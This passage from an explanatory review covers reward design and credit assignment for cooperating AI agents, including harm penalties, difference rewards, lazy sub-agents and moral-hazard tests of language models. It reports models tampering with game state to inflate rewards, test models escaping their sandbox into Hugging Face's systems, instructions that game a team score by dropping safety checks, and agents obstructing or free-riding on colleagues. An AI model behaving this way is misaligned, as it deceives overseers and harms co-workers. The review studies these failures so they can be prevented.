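$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{harm}}(s,a)>\text{threshold}\right]$$

Here *Q* is the return the agent expects from the action, and λ is the size of the penalty. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried leaving the trained agent unchanged and mixing its choices with a classifier's only during play. The table shows the percentage of available points the player earned and how often it reduced other characters' well-being, scaled so that random play is 100.

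| Agent | Points | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 177 |
| Trained on points with the penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained on points, half steered by a classifier during play | 15.6 | 102 |

In these games, training agents on points raised harm by 77 per cent over random play. Adding a penalty for harm to the reward removed about nine tenths of that increase and reduced the points scored by about 7 per cent. Steering the agent after training reduced harm slightly further but reduced the points by nearly half.

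The penalised agents scored nearly as well, so most of the harm can't have been worth many points. It therefore looks more like collateral interference than obstruction. The victims were scripted characters rather than co-workers with their own tasks, and each agent played the same games it had trained on.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains language agents that type commands into a computer, and adds penalties and credits for individual actions to the reward for completing the task. Fixed rules check each action as the agent takes it. A destructive command, such as deleting a directory or dropping a database, receives a penalty on that action, and a required precaution receives a small credit. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents broke the rules 0.66 times per episode, compared with 3.71 times under outcome reward alone. They completed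 about 10 per cent of tasks instead of 12, a difference well within the variation between runs. They also took about three times as many productive actions, so they didn't break fewer rules just by doing less.

Penalties of this kind can give GRPO something to learn from even when every attempt at a task fails, as long as some attempts deleted files and others didn't. But the agent is then learning only from the penalties, and Li and Shi found that agents trained on penalties alone stopped completing any tasks, because doing nothing breaks no rules. For the same reason, they advise against penalising a lack of progress and reserve penalties for acts that a program can recognise.

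Agents in these experiments could obey the rules and still complete their tasks. But obstruction, by definition, increases an agent's reward, so the penalty for it has to be larger than the gain. On the build server, a penalty of 0.1 for blocking would still leave the blocker 0.05 better off, so training would continue to reinforce blocking.

At least one company, OpenAI, now plans to judge conduct this way. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes expanding graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. A similar grader could reward an agent for checking who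 owns a process before stopping it, a check that training in an empty sandbox discourages.

### Social measures as advice

Information about the group can also change behaviour without being part of the reward. The social measures that led Gallego's language models to abandon combat in Gathering also raised the harvest in Cleanup. The group's reward per step rose from 1.79 to 2.75 with programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.14 to 1.37 with programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and their ranges overlapped.

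Gallego's explanation is that the same reward figure can result from opposite mistakes. In Cleanup, a group can earn the same low reward because too few agents clean and no apples grow, or because too many clean and nobody picks the apples. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, while low equality suggests too much, since the cleaners earn less than the others. When the models were given these figures as well as the reward, they wrote programs that sent more agents to clean as pollution rose. When given only the reward, they always assigned cleaning to the same agents. As in Gathering, no model's weights changed, so reinforcement learning on the same figures might have a different effect.

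### Harms that nobody measured

A penalty covers only the harms that its designer anticipated and can detect. A penalty for stopping a colleague's process does not deter an agent from filling the shared disk. A larger penalty can make up for random gaps in detection. If half of all blocks on the build server go unnoticed at random, a penalty of more than 0.3 deters as well as a penalty of more than 0.15 would with perfect detection. But if one method of blocking always escapes notice, no penalty is large enough, and training will favour that method because it still gains 0.15.

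There is some evidence of this kind of displacement. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to increase. They think this happened because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. A developer who measured only killing would have overestimated the improvement, though deceiving someone may well be better than killing them.

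One reply is to measure what people can still do, so that nobody has to list every harm in advance. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied a measure called **empowerment**, the mutual information between a person's next *H* actions and the state that follows them:

$$E^H(s)=I(A_{0:H-1};S_H\mid S_0=s)$$

Empowerment is high when a person's different choices lead to different results, and zero when nothing the person does makes a difference. Researchers trained an assistant to maximise one user's empowerment in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. In 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. With a general measure like empowerment, the designer does not have to list every harm but still has to list everyone who might be harmed.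 Likewise, if the designer's estimate includes nobody who uses the door, the robot with the trolley will block it whatever the value of α.

Agents can also improve a measure without improving what it stands for. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, the model wrote programs that tampered with the game's internal state. Some raised an agent's reward up to 59-fold, and the social measures also improved.

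A better response for shared workspaces is to measure the colleague's result. Whether a colleague's job finished is usually easy to check, and a reward that includes it covers every way of making the job fail, including ways no one has thought of. However, this makes the reward noisier, as team spirit did in OpenAI Five, because many jobs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Colleagues who take advantage

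Selfish agents can exploit an agent that values others unconditionally. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it. Otherwise, a selfish agent could eat the apples while the guilty ones cleaned the river.

A small weight limits the problem. With α at 0.4, an agent leaves its colleague's job alone on the build server, but gives up some of its own success only if the colleague gains more than two and a half times as much. In the experiment with the key, any weight between 1/90 and 1 made the agent return the key without making it wait its turn. A small weight doesn't help when a small sacrifice brings a greedy partner a large gain, as in the game of dividing coins, where even a weight just above 0.1 favoured yielding.

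Another option is to count harm but not help. In one version of *Be Considerate*, the added term becomes

$$\gamma\,\alpha\sum_V P(V)\,\min\bigl(V(s'),V(s_0)\bigr)$$

where *s*₀ is the state in which the agent started. The agent loses reward for leaving someone worse off than before, and gains nothing for leaving them better off. The robot would keep a clear door clear, but wouldn't go out of its way to open one that was already blocked. Colleagues can't then exploit it by asking for favours. They could still exploit it by making themselves easy to harm, for example by leaving an idle job on every server so that the agent never feels free to use one.

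An agent can also make its regard for others depend on how they behave, as the Advantage Alignment agents did when they stopped cooperating with defectors. But retaliation deliberately harms a colleague, and an agent that mistakes an accident for an attack will harm one who did nothing wrong. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on who the colleagues are. An agent that never retaliates may lose a great deal if its colleagues belong to rival companies. When one company runs all the agents, exploitation mostly moves success from one of its tasks to another. In the coin game, a cooperator and a greedy partner together earned less than two cooperators but more than two greedy agents.

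## Deciding which agent and which action gets the credit

Even when the reward counts every colleague's success, the training software still has to work out which agent's actions made the team do well or badly. If it gets this wrong, it can reinforce harmful behaviour despite rewarding the right result.

On the shared build server, an agent that blocks its colleague lowers the expected team sum from 1.2 to 0.95, so on average training on the team sum discourages blocking. But training uses individual episodes, whose results depend partly on luck. If the two agents succeed or fail independently, an episode with a block earns more than an episode without one about 21 per cent of the time. Suppose the team has eight more agents, each of which succeeds with probability 0.6 whether or not anyone blocks. The block still lowers the expected sum by 0.25, but with the added variation from the other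 eight, the episode with the block earns more about 37 per cent of the time. Each time that happens, training makes blocking more likely. The errors average out over many episodes, but a language model may get only a handful of attempts at each task.

Rewarding each agent for its own result removes most of this noise but brings back the incentive to block.

### Paying agents for the difference they make

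A **difference reward** keeps the team's result as the goal but pays each agent only for its own effect on that result. Wolpert and Tumer described an early version in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the formula as

$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

where *z* is what all the agents do and the state they do it in, *G* is the team's result, and *z*₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent *i*'s contribution. On the build server, *G* is the team sum. Without agent *i*, its colleague has the server to itself and succeeds with probability 0.8.

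| Agent *i* | G(z) | G(z₋ᵢ) | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its colleague alone | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Blocks its colleague | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

Blocking lowers the agent's difference reward by 0.25, as much as it lowers the team sum, because nothing agent *i* does can change the subtracted term. The difference reward is less noisy than the team sum because, in the team of ten, the successes of the eight unaffected agents appear in both terms and cancel out. It also penalizes collateral interference. An agent that doesn't block its colleague gets 0.4 instead of its own 0.6, because its ordinary use of the server lowers the colleague's chance of success by 0.2.

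According to *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019), the practical difficulty is calculating what would have happened without the agent. Developers can sometimes rerun a simulation, but otherwise they have to estimate. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) uses a version in which the agent stays in the environment but takes a default action. If the default is to leave the colleague alone, blocking earns −0.25 and leaving it alone earns 0. If the default is to block, blocking earns 0 and leaving it alone earns +0.25. Leaving the colleague alone is better by 0.25 under either default. In definitions of harm, by contrast, the choice of default can determine whether an act counts as harmful.

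A **counterfactual baseline** avoids choosing a default by comparing an action with the average of everything the agent might have done. The best-known example is COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients), which credits agent *i*'s action with

$$A^i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b)\,Q\bigl(s,(a^{-i},b)\bigr)$$

*Q* is the team's expected return in state *s* when the agents take the joint action *a*. The sum runs over agent *i*'s possible actions *b*, each weighted by its probability under the agent's policy, while the other agents' actions *a*⁻ⁱ stay fixed. For an agent that currently blocks half the time, the average is 1.075, so blocking gets a credit of −0.125 and leaving the colleague alone gets +0.125.

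A separate network called a critic estimates *Q*, so nobody has to rerun the episode. But if the critic has no information about the colleague's job, it can't attribute that job's failure to the agent that blocked it. And no method of assigning credit can protect a colleague if *G* leaves out that colleague's result.

Like the simplest definition of harm, difference rewards fail when two agents each do enough to destroy a third agent's job, because neither agent's reward falls. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. In each order, the loss is assigned to whichever of the two destructive agents joins first, so on average each bears half of it. An exact calculation needs the team's result for every subset of agents, or 1,024 subsets for a team of ten. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes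 a training method for teams of language-model planners and workers that adds a credit based on Shapley values to the shared reward.

### Agents that stop contributing

Shared reward can also lead an agent to do too little. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) explains that a lazy agent often receives more reward than it contributed, so it has little reason to improve. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another cause. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments tend to disrupt the first agent and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay out of the way by doing nothing.

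Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a system where two language-model agents solve mathematics problems together. A planner sets intermediate goals and a reasoner carries out the steps. The same model plays both roles. Training gives every turn the same credit, based on the final answer.

To measure how much a turn mattered, the researchers hid it from the model and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Afterwards, the reasoner's influence had dropped markedly, and the reasoner often copied or summarised the planner's message or left its turn blank. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 per cent to 74.4 per cent after training. Instructing the trained agents to avoid trivial replies raised it to 75.6 per cent,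 though the reasoner still had less influence than before training. The differences in accuracy are small, so the fall in influence is better evidence of laziness.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides the credit for each turn by the number of turns in the run. A turn in a successful two-turn run therefore counts three times as much as a turn in a successful six-turn run. Runs with a lazy reasoner were shorter early in training, so their successes earned more credit per turn. The researchers add that short failures are penalised less, but their formula penalises each turn of a short failure more, because it divides penalties in the same way. The division should therefore favour lazy runs only when they succeed more often than average. Removing it reduced the laziness but didn't end it, so the shared credit may well be part of the cause.

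As a further remedy, Zhang and colleagues give credit for influence on later turns. This might be risky in a workspace where agents can obstruct each other, because an agent that misleads its partner or disrupts its plan also has a large influence. Credit for influence therefore has to depend on whether the influence helped, and they combine it with the outcome reward.

### When attempts at the same task can reach each other

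GRPO's way of comparing attempts could itself create an incentive to obstruct. If we ignore the division into rounds, the advantage that Piche and colleagues calculated for run *i* in a group of *K* runs is

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If the agent's action in run *i* lowers the reward of one other run by δ, the advantage of run *i* rises by δ/(*K* − 1), even if its own reward stays the same. With 8 runs and a fall of 0.4, the rise is 0.4/7, or about 0.057. This is slightly more than the 0.05 of reward that the agent loses by blocking on the build server, so blocking would increase its advantage even if it had no use for the server it freed. A command that lowered the reward of all seven other runs by 0.4 would raise the advantage by the full 0.4. In effect, the formula turns an individual reward into a relative one, with a weight of −1/7 on the reward of each other run.

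The blocked run's advantage also falls by 0.4, so training discourages whatever the agent was doing in that run, even if it was working well. Because all eight runs come from the same policy, that policy shifts towards blocking and away from the blocked agent's behaviour.

This can happen only if the runs share something they can change, such as a directory or a database. If the runs are in separate sandboxes, the agent's actions in one run can't affect another, so δ is zero. The risk is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. A faulty set-up like the one that put Anthropic's mathematics agents in the same directory could create the risk if training also compared those agents' rewards within a group. A developer can remove it by isolating the runs, without changing the reward.

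### Who pays to warn a colleague?

Laziness can be a sensible response to incentives as well as a failure of learning. Economists call it **moral hazard** when somebody bears the cost of an effort that others can't easily observe. In Bengt Holmström's theory of how this affects teams, each member chooses how much effort to make and receives only a share of what the team produces. If an effort costs *c* and adds *B* to the team's output, it benefits the team when *B* > *c*, but a member who receives a share φ gains from it only when φ*B* > *c*. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game to test how language models act when *c* is between φ*B* and *B*, where the effort benefits the team but not the member who makes it.

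Each agent has a case with several options whose values it can see. One option is unsafe, but the agent can't see which. Only one other agent can check which it is. Checking lowers that agent's payoff by 0.10 and means giving up a question of its own worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning, and finally every agent chooses an option. With two agents, each earns 0.15 for choosing the best safe option in its own case and another 0.50 if both do. In the standard version the option with the highest value is always the unsafe one, so an agent that goes by value alone chooses wrongly. The table gives an agent's payoff if both agents pass on what they learn, choose correctly when warned and choose wrongly when not warned.

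| | Partner checks | Partner doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent doesn't check | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both check. But an agent that cares only about its own payoff should check only if it thinks its partner is more than 90 per cent likely to check. If one agent checks and the other doesn't, the one that doesn't is free-riding rather than obstructing.

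To separate selfishness from doubts about the partner, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. The pair succeeded if the model checked and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share φ and its partner the rest. If the check costs *k*, the model's own gain from checking is

$$m=\varphi-0.35-k$$

so a selfish model should start checking when its share exceeds 0.35 + *k*. Malenfant calls this the private-share boundary. At all nine costs tested, from 0 to 0.40, checking was worth more to the pair than it cost. Each model made 3,015 decisions. The table shows how often it checked, in per cent.

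| Model | Checking loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 | All decisions where checking loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |

Sol, Nemotron and Opus switched between checking and not checking close to the predicted boundary, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. Opus's accuracy is misleading, because it seldom checked when checking would lose it 0.05 but checked more often when the loss was larger. Muse and Fable checked more than half the time at every combination of loss and share, so they had no measurable switching point. All five models correctly answered at least 99.7 per cent of separate questions about the payoffs, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences.

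Fable's choices resemble those of an agent with a high weight on others (α). With no share of the success and a 0.40 loss from checking, an agent would need an α above 0.75 to help, twice the α needed to stop it from blocking on the build server. Sol's choices fit an α of 0. But the prompt told the models to go by their own payoff, so Sol and Nemotron were following instructions. The prompt also asked for a brief explanation that included a check on safety or format, and the game called the bad option "unsafe". Fable's explanations often acknowledged the loss and then put safety first, so its choices may reflect a strong reaction to the idea of danger as much as concern for a colleague.

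When the models played the whole game with each other in the standard version, Sol checked every time, Opus 90 per cent of the time and Fable only 26.7 per cent, and Fable's teams never succeeded. A model that helps when a script guarantees that its help will work may not help when it has to rely on a partner.

Opus checked 90 per cent of the time in teams of two but 14.7 per cent in teams of ten, although team success still earned each agent 0.50. Sol still checked 96 per cent of the time. Under the game's payoffs, a selfish agent in a team of ten should check only if it thinks each of the other nine is at least 98.8 per cent likely to do the same. Free-riding may therefore become more common as a team grows, even if nobody's reward shrinks.

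These experiments compare finished models with different and mostly undisclosed training, so they can't show whether outcome reward made any of them more or less willing to help. Malenfant trained some smaller models with reinforcement learning, but rewarded them for matching a target action and giving a valid explanation, not for the outcome of the game.

### A perfect team score without the help

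Malenfant also used GEPA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. The model reads records of its own games and their scores, then rewrites its instructions to raise the score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. Its new instructions were to assume that the highest-value option was unsafe and to take the next one.

When Malenfant made which option was unsafe independent of value, the same instructions succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.1 per cent for Muse's original instructions. When the lowest-value option was always the unsafe one, they never succeeded, compared with 100 per cent for the originals. With Opus, GEPA produced three sets of instructions that all scored 100 per cent in the standard game. One set made the model check every time, and it also worked in the other versions. The other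 two sets, which hardly ever made the model check, failed in those versions just as Muse's did.

Malenfant deliberately built the shortcut into the game, so the experiment doesn't show how common such shortcuts are. Dropping the checks wasn't unfair to anyone while the shortcut worked, since every agent got the right answer with less effort. But the team's score didn't show that the agents had stopped warning each other, so a developer would probably have noticed only when conditions changed.

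**CREDIT**, Malenfant's alternative, also rewrites instructions but scores them partly by what each check changes. For every situation, it creates several versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so that no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It then replays each version with the agent checking and with the agent answering its own question instead. The credit depends on the net value of the information,

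$$\mathrm{VOI}=R(\text{check})-\max R(\text{no check})$$

where *R* is the average score of the agents in the game. Suppose that the partner checks as well. If the partner would choose wrongly without a warning, the check raises *R* from 0.20 to 0.55, so its value is 0.35. If the partner would have guessed correctly, not checking would have given 0.775, so the value is −0.225.

An agent receives credit only if it checks in every version. The credit is the lowest value across the versions, or zero if that value is negative. In this example, the agent would get no credit for a check that saves its partner in some versions, because the partner would have guessed correctly in others. But CREDIT also scores instructions by their worst result. Under that scoring, two agents that check get 0.55, compared with 0.20 if one leaves its partner to guess wrongly.

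With CREDIT, both Muse and Opus checked, passed on the information and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. OLMo-7B, a much smaller model, reached 42.2 per cent team success in the standard game, compared with 2.9 per cent under GEPA. But the models did not learn when help was needed, and kept checking where it had no benefit. When the highest-value option was always safe, Opus still checked every time, giving up 0.45 to do so, though its partner would have chosen just as well without a warning.

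### How developers reward sub-agents

Developers now train language models to divide a task among sub-agents, which makes credit assignment a practical problem. Three published methods give credit to sub-agents in different ways.

| Method | What training changes | What a sub-agent's credit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| WideSeek-R1 | One model that plays every role | Mainly whether the final answer is correct |
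| M-GRPO | Separate models for the lead agent and the sub-agents | 0.4 final answer, 0.5 quality of its own subtask, 0.1 format |
| PARL | Only the lead agent | Nothing, because its weights stay frozen |

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fill in large tables of facts. A lead agent can send out up to ten sub-agents at a time to search. Every agent in a run, and every word it writes, gets the same advantage. The researchers chose this simple rule because they thought agents might game a more complex one. Training raised the model's score on a search benchmark from 31.2 to 40.0 per cent.

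Xu and colleagues acknowledge that shared credit can't distinguish a bad plan from a sub-agent's mistake. For the same reason, a sub-agent that disrupted another's search would get full credit whenever the final answer was right. But it would have no lasting incentive to disrupt the search, because it gains only when the team does. The lead agent could also learn to create more and more sub-agents without improving the answer. To prevent this waste, the researchers average over the agents in each run, so that runs with many sub-agents don't dominate training.

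*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-GRPO, which rewards each sub-agent for both the team's final answer and its own subtask. A language model judges how well it did the subtask. The researchers explain that too much weight on the final answer would punish sub-agents for other agents' failures, while too much on the subtask would let them pursue scores that don't help the team. Training the sub-agents' model along with the lead agent's beat training only the lead agent's on all three benchmarks, but the main experiments didn't vary the weights on the two rewards.

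The individual part of this reward could, in principle, encourage obstruction. If sub-agents competed for a scarce resource, one could increase its expected reward by blocking another whenever doing so raised its own quality score by more than 0.8 times the fall in the team's chance of a correct answer.

M-GRPO also compares each sub-agent with an average over 64 sub-agent records, eight from each of eight runs, including those of other sub-agents in its own run. Giving each run a separate sandbox doesn't isolate these sub-agents from each other. If one lowered another's quality score from 1 to 0, its own advantage would rise by 0.5/64, or about 0.008, before rescaling. A fall of just over two percentage points in the team's chance of success would cancel this small gain. Hong and colleagues' sub-agents could only search and read web pages, so they had little opportunity to interfere with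 each other.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used PARL (Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning) for its model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the most openly documented industrial case of its kind. PARL does not train the sub-agents. According to the paper *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this avoids both unstable training and uncertainty about which agent deserves the credit.

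Frozen sub-agents can't learn to obstruct each other while the lead agent is being trained, but they keep any such habits from earlier training. Prompting Guide, a website about working with language models, explains that the sub-agents come from earlier versions of the same model and that the lead agent's training treats their actions as part of its environment. If the sub-agents interfered with one another, the lead agent could learn to give them tasks that keep them apart, but it could also learn to use extra sub-agents to make up for the ones that failed.

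## Who the agent trains with

A developer can change an agent's behaviour without changing its reward by changing the agents it trains with. Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy when they trained on individual reward with copies of themselves, but a new model with the same reward learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent. Training partners affect how much reward each action gets. They also affect which situations come up, and so which mistakes the agent can make and have corrected during training.

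### Partners who never vary

In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gave both cooks 20 points for each soup, so neither could gain by hindering the other. Some agents trained by self-play, playing with copies of themselves. Others trained in a small population, where the software regularly replaced the worst agents with altered copies of the best. A third group trained with a network that imitated recorded human players.

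The first two kinds of agent scored very well with their own kind and much worse with a second imitation of human play that the researchers had reserved for testing. Sixty people each played five kitchens with one kind of agent. Agents trained with the first imitation scored higher overall than either of the other kinds. They scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining two.

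In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents usually expected everyone to circle in one direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents waited by one pot for the person to collect the soup while the person was filling the other. This is collateral interference, because a collision also delays the agent and reduces the reward both cooks share. Carroll and colleagues describe the behavior in both kitchens as informal observations and didn't count how often it happened. The agents had learned habits that worked with their training partners, who shared them and never went the other way.

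Success against human champions doesn't rule out this problem. Carroll and colleagues explain that an agent in a two-player game with one winner can plan for the best possible opponent, because any mistake the opponent makes helps it. But in a shared task, an agent that plans for the best possible partner does worse when the partner does something else.

Human imitations also behave erratically, so training with one may have prepared the agents for more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because training in a population should have had the same benefit and didn't. But a population restocked with copies of its best members may not be very varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained with partners made to follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people playing with this agent averaged a higher score than the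 3.25 expected with an expert human partner.

Partners also need to differ in their goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners varied in skill but had all learned from the game's own reward. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

### A policy that had never met a rival

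de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated a freight market where carriers negotiate prices with shippers. After the negotiations, a matching procedure pairs the two sides, and shippers prefer their cheapest agreed deal. A carrier can therefore agree a price and still lose the shipper to a rival.

The researchers trained two policies with the same algorithm. One negotiated with a single shipper at a time, with no rivals, and received a higher reward for a better price. The other trained alongside one or two rival carriers. It received the reward for its price only if it won the match, and lost 0.15 if a rival took the shipper. Both then competed, with their weights frozen, against seven other negotiating programs. The table shows how often each policy won a match as a carrier and its average margin per negotiation in dollars, with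 a simple rule-based program for comparison.

| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without rivals | 62%, 90.4 | 84%, 142.0 | 16%, 40.8 |
| Trained with rivals | 92%, 28.7 | 93%, 35.5 | 92%, 36.4 |
| Written rules | 93%, −45.8 | 93%, −18.5 | 94%, −62.1 |

When carriers had to compete for scarce shippers, the policy trained without rivals lost most of its matches. The few deals it won made about $250 profit each, so it still earned slightly more than the policy trained with rivals. That policy earned little partly because, through a fault in its training, the input describing how its other negotiations were going never varied, so it couldn't learn to ask for more when they were going well.

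The rule-based program also kept its match rate stable, without any training, so the results don't show that training with rivals caused the stability. They do show that a policy that does well alone can fail when others compete for the same thing. None of the carriers could block a rival, so the tournament can't show whether training with rivals makes an agent more or less likely to obstruct them.

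### Why retaliation needs a second meeting

A partner that responds to bad treatment can make it unprofitable, but only if the two meet again. On the shared build server, blocking a colleague gains an agent 0.15 once, then costs it 0.25 on every later task if the two go on blocking each other. If γ is the probability that the two share another task after each one, blocking doesn't pay when

$$0.15\le 0.25\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

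which means that γ is at least 0.375. In a single encounter γ is zero and nothing deters the agent. Anonymous encounters are similar even if they happen often, because the victim doesn't know whom to block in return.

Agents also need some record of the past. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that an agent which sees only the current screen can't reward past cooperation, because the screen doesn't show who cooperated.

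Even when agents meet again and remember earlier rounds, they may not learn to cooperate. Mutual defection remains stable in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating with someone who always defects only loses points. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners in a version where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The agents could respond to the previous round, yet they averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

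### Anticipating how a partner will learn

Independent learners miss the effect of their behaviour on what their partner learns. Foerster and colleagues' method, called LOLA, adds this effect to the update. If θ¹ and θ² are the weights of the two policies and V¹ and V² the agents' expected returns, agent 1 changes its weights by

$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

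where δ and η are step sizes. The first term is ordinary training on individual reward. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from changes in its partner's weights with how agent 1's own weights influence those changes. If retaliating against defection makes the partner learn to cooperate, this term credits agent 1 for the benefit. Ordinary training would count only the immediate cost of retaliating.

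With this update, the agents played tit-for-tat about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for independent learners, and their average score was −1.06. In the Coin Game, where independent learners grab every coin, about 80 per cent of the coins these agents picked up were their own colour.

LOLA still gives no weight to the partner's reward. Paired with an independent learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA agent gained more. The method also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents are paired, each tries to influence the other without accounting for the other's influence on it, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. LOLA also needs access to the partner's parameters. When agents had to estimate these from behaviour, the share of coins they picked up in their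 own colour fell to about 60 per cent.

### Retaliating and then forgiving

Lerer and Peysakhovich built retaliation into an agent directly. They trained a selfish policy on individual reward and a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from cooperation, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the departure to estimate what the partner gained. Once the total gain passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy until the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

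In the Coin Game, they compared this agent with agents that always used the cooperative policy or always used the selfish one. They also compared it with an agent that switched permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner took an action that the agent's own cooperative policy wouldn't have taken.

| Agent | Points with its own kind | Points lost to a selfish partner, compared with being selfish | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
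|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Retaliates and forgives | 63 | 16 | +33 |
| Retaliates for good | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the forgiving agent made cooperation the more profitable choice for its partner. The unforgiving agent did no better than a selfish one, even when paired with another unforgiving agent, because it treated harmless differences in play as defection. The forgiving agent judged its partner by what the partner gained, so it could tolerate unfamiliar ways of cooperating.

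Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's behaviour and trained a new agent against it on individual reward. The new agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with the one that retaliated and forgave. In the second case, both players earned more than two selfish players did. Since only the partner differed, this is strong evidence that training partners can change what an agent learns from an individual reward. But the retaliating partner had a simulator of the game and exact information about its opponent's earnings.

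### Choosing whom to work with

An agent can also respond to bad treatment by choosing a different partner. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained groups of agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding each agent for its own points. When the software paired them at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting. In another version, each agent chose its partner after seeing every candidate's last move, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse.

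These agents also defected at first. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. From about 5,000 episodes the victims learned to retaliate, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. It became mostly stable after about 15,000. Agents that tried random moves too often cooperated less, and agents that tried them too rarely didn't reach the cooperative phase even with twice as many episodes.

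An agent that passes over a defector gains a better partner, and would gain just as much if the defector found work with someone else, so this isn't obstruction. But the system sometimes penalised the agents that kept it stable by punishing cheats. They punished by defecting, and others were then less likely to choose them because their last move was a defection. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and still benefited from the punishment.

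### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training with varied partners could produce cooperation without a built-in rule for retaliating, a choice of partner or LOLA's extra term. Their learners were small neural networks that chose each move based on the whole history of the current game. Each game was 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2.

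Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against opponents with fixed policies. Each fixed opponent had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Learners weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer this from the opponent's moves.

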